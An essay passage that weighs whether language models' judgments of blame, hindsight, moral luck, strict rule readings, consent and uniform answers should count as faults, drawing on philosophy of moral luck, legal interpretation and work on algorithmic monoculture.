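Almeida and colleagues mention that some might want models to agree with people out of respect for democratic ideals, even where people seem biased. They don't develop the argument, but it might go like this. A chatbot that advises millions of people on who is to blame has some influence on how a society holds people to account. If the company developing it trains it towards a view that most of the public rejects, the company has decided something that the public should decide.

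But democracies hold debates, elect representatives and protect minorities rather than simply adopting most people's first reaction to a story. An average rating on a seven-point scale involves no debate, representation or protection for minorities. The argument therefore supports giving the public a say in how models judge, which is different from copying survey answers.

The case for calling a divergence a fault is stronger when a court needs the ordinary meaning of a word. If the legal question is what the public understands by "vehicle", a model that departs from the public's understanding has made a mistake. Fairness also favors the ordinary meaning, because people can only obey a rule if they can tell what its words forbid. But the law gives some words a technical meaning, as the Model Penal Code does with recklessness, and a juror applying that definition has to set aside any looser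 use of the word. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would notice, which may be more than most people notice.

Even where people's judgments are the right standard, their answers depend on how researchers ask, as with Anna and Beth. People also gave more weight to a rule's text when they had longer to think or when researchers added a question about blame. A single experiment can also produce two different answers for a model to match. Among people who read about both mothers, the average blame rating was higher for Anna, although a large majority rated the two women equally.

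Which human judgments a model should match depends on how it is used. A lawyer predicting how a jury will react to a drowning needs a model that matches the judgments of people who know only one outcome, including their bias. Someone deciding whether to forgive a careless babysitter would probably prefer the judgment people reach after considering both outcomes.

### Correcting a bias past the point of agreement

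Almeida and colleagues argue that if an outcome effect is a bias, developers should not aim for perfect agreement with people. Suppose that after learning a flood happened, people rate it as 10 percentage points more probable and a model rates it as 40 points more probable. As a developer gradually removed the model's bias, the model's effect would approach people's 10 points and then move away from it as it fell to zero.

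| Model's hindsight effect | Difference from people | Difference from an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 30 | 40 |
| 25 points | 15 | 25 |
| 10 points | 0 | 10 |
| None | 10 | 0 |

If a model is more biased than people, reducing its bias at first raises its agreement with them. Agreement peaks when the model is as biased as people are, then falls as the developer removes the remaining bias. A developer who looked only at agreement would stop when the model's effect reached 10 points, the same as people's, and mistake any further improvement for a decline. They also couldn't tell a model with a 20-point effect from one with no bias, since both differ from people by 10 points.

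Almeida and colleagues state the argument in terms of correlations, but the rise and fall should be easier to see in the gap between the two endings' ratings.

The argument also requires the effect to be a bias. It clearly is one in judgments of what Ms Russel had reason to believe, because a later downpour cannot change the evidence she had. It is less clearly one in judgments of the objective probability. Suppose somebody thinks her river is equally likely to be one that floods in 5% of years or one that floods in 45%. His best estimate of this year's risk is 25%. If the river then floods, the probability that it is the riskier kind rises to 90%, and his estimate of what the risk had been should rise to 41%. A model with no outcome effect here would be failing to use relevant evidence. If an expert has testified that the risk was 5%, this reason for raising the estimate does not apply.

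Almeida and colleagues give doubtful grounds for suggesting that models may already be less biased than people in the stories about deception. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro were more likely than people to give the answers that the experimenters expected in those stories, but GPT-4 did so less often than people in all three stories where deception was meant to be obligatory, and the experimenters' expectations may not be correct. An experiment can show that an effect exists, but we need a view about the right answer before we can call the effect a bias. For the effect of outcomes on blame, we have to decide whether luck can make somebody more blameworthy.

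### The case against resultant luck

In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor argue that luck in how an act turns out cannot change how blameworthy a person is. In their example, Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, and Brian kills a pedestrian. The outcome is worse in Brian's case, but a worse outcome doesn't have to mean more blame, since one earthquake can be worse than another without anybody being to blame. Enoch and Marmor hold that a person is responsible for the consequences of an act only as far as he could have foreseen them when he chose it. Arnold could foresee a death as well as Brian could, so on their view the two are equally blameworthy.

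Many people still think that Brian should get a longer sentence. Enoch and Marmor reply that how blameworthy someone is and how others should react to him are separate questions. For example, punishment is also meant to deter, and an accident is some evidence that the driver was more reckless than he seems. These considerations could justify punishing Brian more, even if he is no more at fault. If they don't, the practice of punishing drivers like him more may need reform.

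They also accept that Brian should feel worse than Arnold, and they attribute this partly to doubt, since Brian can never be sure how careless he was. To remove the doubt, they imagine a person facing two identical handles, one of which will prevent a disaster while the other does nothing. He can't tell which is which, guesses wrong, and a hundred people die. Enoch and Marmor think it would be irrational for him to reproach himself. This is convincing, but he did nothing wrong, so a defender of resultant luck can say that a bad outcome adds to blame only when the person was already at fault, as Brian was.

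The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer argument by Matt Talbert that avoids this reply because both agents in its example are guilty. Two assassins shoot the same victim. In one version, either shot would have killed him. In the other, both shots were needed. Theories of causation differ on which version has each assassin contributing more to the death. If a larger contribution made an assassin more blameworthy, we would have to settle that dispute to know how much to blame him. Talbert finds this implausible and concludes that the outcome does not affect the degree of blame.

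### The case for resultant luck

In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman defends the opposite view with an example of three assassins who all plan a murder. Sneezy would have shot, but a sneezing fit at the crucial moment prevents her. Off-Target shoots, but a bird flies into the bullet's path. Bullseye shoots and kills her victim.

Many philosophers who reject resultant luck agree that Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy because she tried to kill somebody. Yet only an allergy prevented Sneezy from trying. Hartman argues that if luck can affect blame in this case, we have good reason to think it can also make Bullseye more blameworthy than Off-Target, whose attempt failed only because of a bird. In both pairs, the women have nearly the same state of mind and the worse event depends on a voluntary act.

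The obvious objection is that Off-Target made a choice that Sneezy never got to make, whereas Bullseye and Off-Target made the same choice. Hartman replies that this matters only if blame depends entirely on what people freely do, which is the point in dispute. But his argument relies on treating the sneeze and the bird as the same kind of luck, and his opponents have no more reason to accept that than he has to accept their view of blame.

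An opponent could also reply that Sneezy is just as blameworthy as Off-Target. Hartman thinks that blaming people for what they would have done has absurd results. For example, a woman could blame her husband for gambling away their savings because he would do so if he lost his job, even though he still has it and has never gambled recklessly. But Sneezy has planned a murder and the husband has planned nothing, so someone who blames people for their intentions can treat Sneezy and Off-Target alike without blaming the husband.

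Hartman also thinks that many people consider the two drivers equally blameworthy because they correctly notice that neither driver is a worse person than the other, and wrongly infer that neither deserves more blame. If participants in the experiments made this mistake, their equal ratings of Anna and Beth would be weak evidence against resultant luck. Researchers could check by asking participants separately how bad a person each mother is and how much blame she deserves for what happened.

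The case against resultant luck seems somewhat stronger, because it can explain why we treat Brian more harshly without making his guilt depend on where a pedestrian was. But the dispute is far from settled, and whether some models are at fault depends on it. When GPT-4 considered both farm owners together, it rated their risk and negligence as equal but gave more blame to the owner whose workers died. Most people did not blame her more, which was correct on Enoch and Marmor's view but a mistake on Hartman's.

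Other results are faults on either view. Claude 2.1 rated the unlucky owner as more aware of the danger, but neither side thinks that a flood can change what she knew beforehand. It is harder to say whether a model's outcome effect on blame is too large, because Hartman argues that the unlucky agent is more blameworthy but doesn't show by how much. Even if he is right, a model with a larger effect than people might be giving luck too much weight, or people might be giving it too little.

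A legal question can have a different answer from the moral one. Herstein's *Legal Luck* defines legal luck as occurring when a person's legal rights, liabilities or culpability depend on facts outside their control. Enoch's *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice* argues that because there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. That is an argument for changing the law, so a model asked what sentence Brian faces today still has to take the death into account.

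### Strict readings of rules

Whether a model's judgment about a rule violation is a fault also depends on one's theory of legal interpretation. A textualist can argue that legislators voted for the words, and that a judge who looks for a purpose behind them may find the one he prefers. A purposivist can reply that legislators choose words for a reason, and that keeping Fuller's memorial truck out of the park would serve no purpose anyone had in mind. People and models both let a rule's purpose influence their judgments, so a strict textualist would regard their agreement as a shared mistake, while a purposivist would object that both gave the text too much weight.

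Nunes and colleagues say that agreement with people is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for competence with rules. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness either, because people and models can make the same error.

In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o, unlike the judges, followed the precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant. Both differences are faults if the model should decide as judges do. If it should decide as an unbiased judge would, ignoring sympathy looks like an improvement, but following such a weak precedent may not be.

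Katz and Zamir's models are harder to defend. When told to follow the law, they largely disregarded injustice in the particular case. A formalist would approve, but someone who thinks judges should sometimes depart from a rule to avoid serious injustice would call this a fault.

### Consent given without thought

The models from 2023 rated consent as less valid when a capable person had not thought the decision through, while people did not. This is a fault if the standard is what people judge, and probably still a fault if the standard is what they would judge without bias, because nobody has identified a bias behind their answers. Perhaps people assume that a capable adult who agrees quickly already knows what she wants, which is a reasonable inference.

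The scholarly view that valid consent must be autonomous doesn't settle whether the person has to reflect before consenting. One reason to require reflection is that one purpose of consent is to let people live by their own preferences, and a hasty "yes" may not express them. But a surgeon usually can't tell how carefully a patient has thought before signing the form. If unreflective consent were invalid, he could operate in good faith without her valid consent.

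The second argument seems stronger for everyday dealings, and it supports people's answers over the models'. But the models only rated unreflective consent as less valid than careful consent, and GPT-4 rated it well above the midpoint of the scale. A lower rating could reasonably mean that the patient's consent was good enough but she should have thought longer. Llama 2's ratings were very low even for careful consent, which, taken at face value, is a fault by any of the standards.

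### The same answer for everybody

Three of the 2023 models always answered that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, although about a fifth of people disagree. Those answers misrepresent public opinion, but the same answer may be fine when one person asks the question, since the majority's view is at least defensible and a single answer cannot show how opinion is divided. And if the question has a correct answer, a model should give it every time.

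Uniform answers can still do harm when many people rely on them. Suppose a tenant often breaks the letter of house rules in harmless ways, and ten landlords accuse him of violations. If human arbitrators were evenly divided over such cases and decided independently, he would lose five disputes on average, and the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand. If every landlord consults the same model and it applies rules strictly, he loses all ten. Each decision is defensible, but so is the opposite decision, which he never gets. If the model applied rules leniently, he would win every time, which might be just as unfair to the landlords.

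*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the underlying problem outcome homogenization, in which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. In its tests on standard datasets, sharing training data increased homogenization, generally more for individuals than for groups. Results for systems built on a shared foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes such a system as a bottleneck because the people it repeatedly rejects may be shut out of many opportunities at once.

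Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this worry is overstated, at least for hiring. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. An applicant whom one firm rejects may become the next firm's first choice once the better-ranked candidates have jobs. This is a good reply for hiring, but there is no fixed number of findings of fault. The tenant's chances don't improve when somebody else loses a dispute, so a shared model can find him at fault every time.

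Uniformity can also make decisions less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them would use alone. A simpler example is a panel of five judges who are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five instead follow the same model, which is right 80% of the time, the panel is also right only 80% of the time. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the advantage of a human panel would be smaller.

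Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms has this advantage when each is about as good as the shared one. But they point out that a single system could combine many algorithms and do at least as well, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one in practice. A shared system may also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because its results come from one source. It also treats like cases alike, which a litigant might value more than the chance of a friendlier judge.

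Raising the temperature until a fifth of the model's answers gave the minority view would be a poor remedy. The answers would then match public opinion overall, but whether a landlord was told that the tenant had broken the rule would depend on a random draw. Where people disagree for good reasons, a better remedy is to include the disagreement in the answer. The model could tell every landlord that the tenant broke the letter of the rule, that no harm resulted, and that people are divided over whether this counts as a violation. The landlords would all get the same answer but could still reach different decisions.
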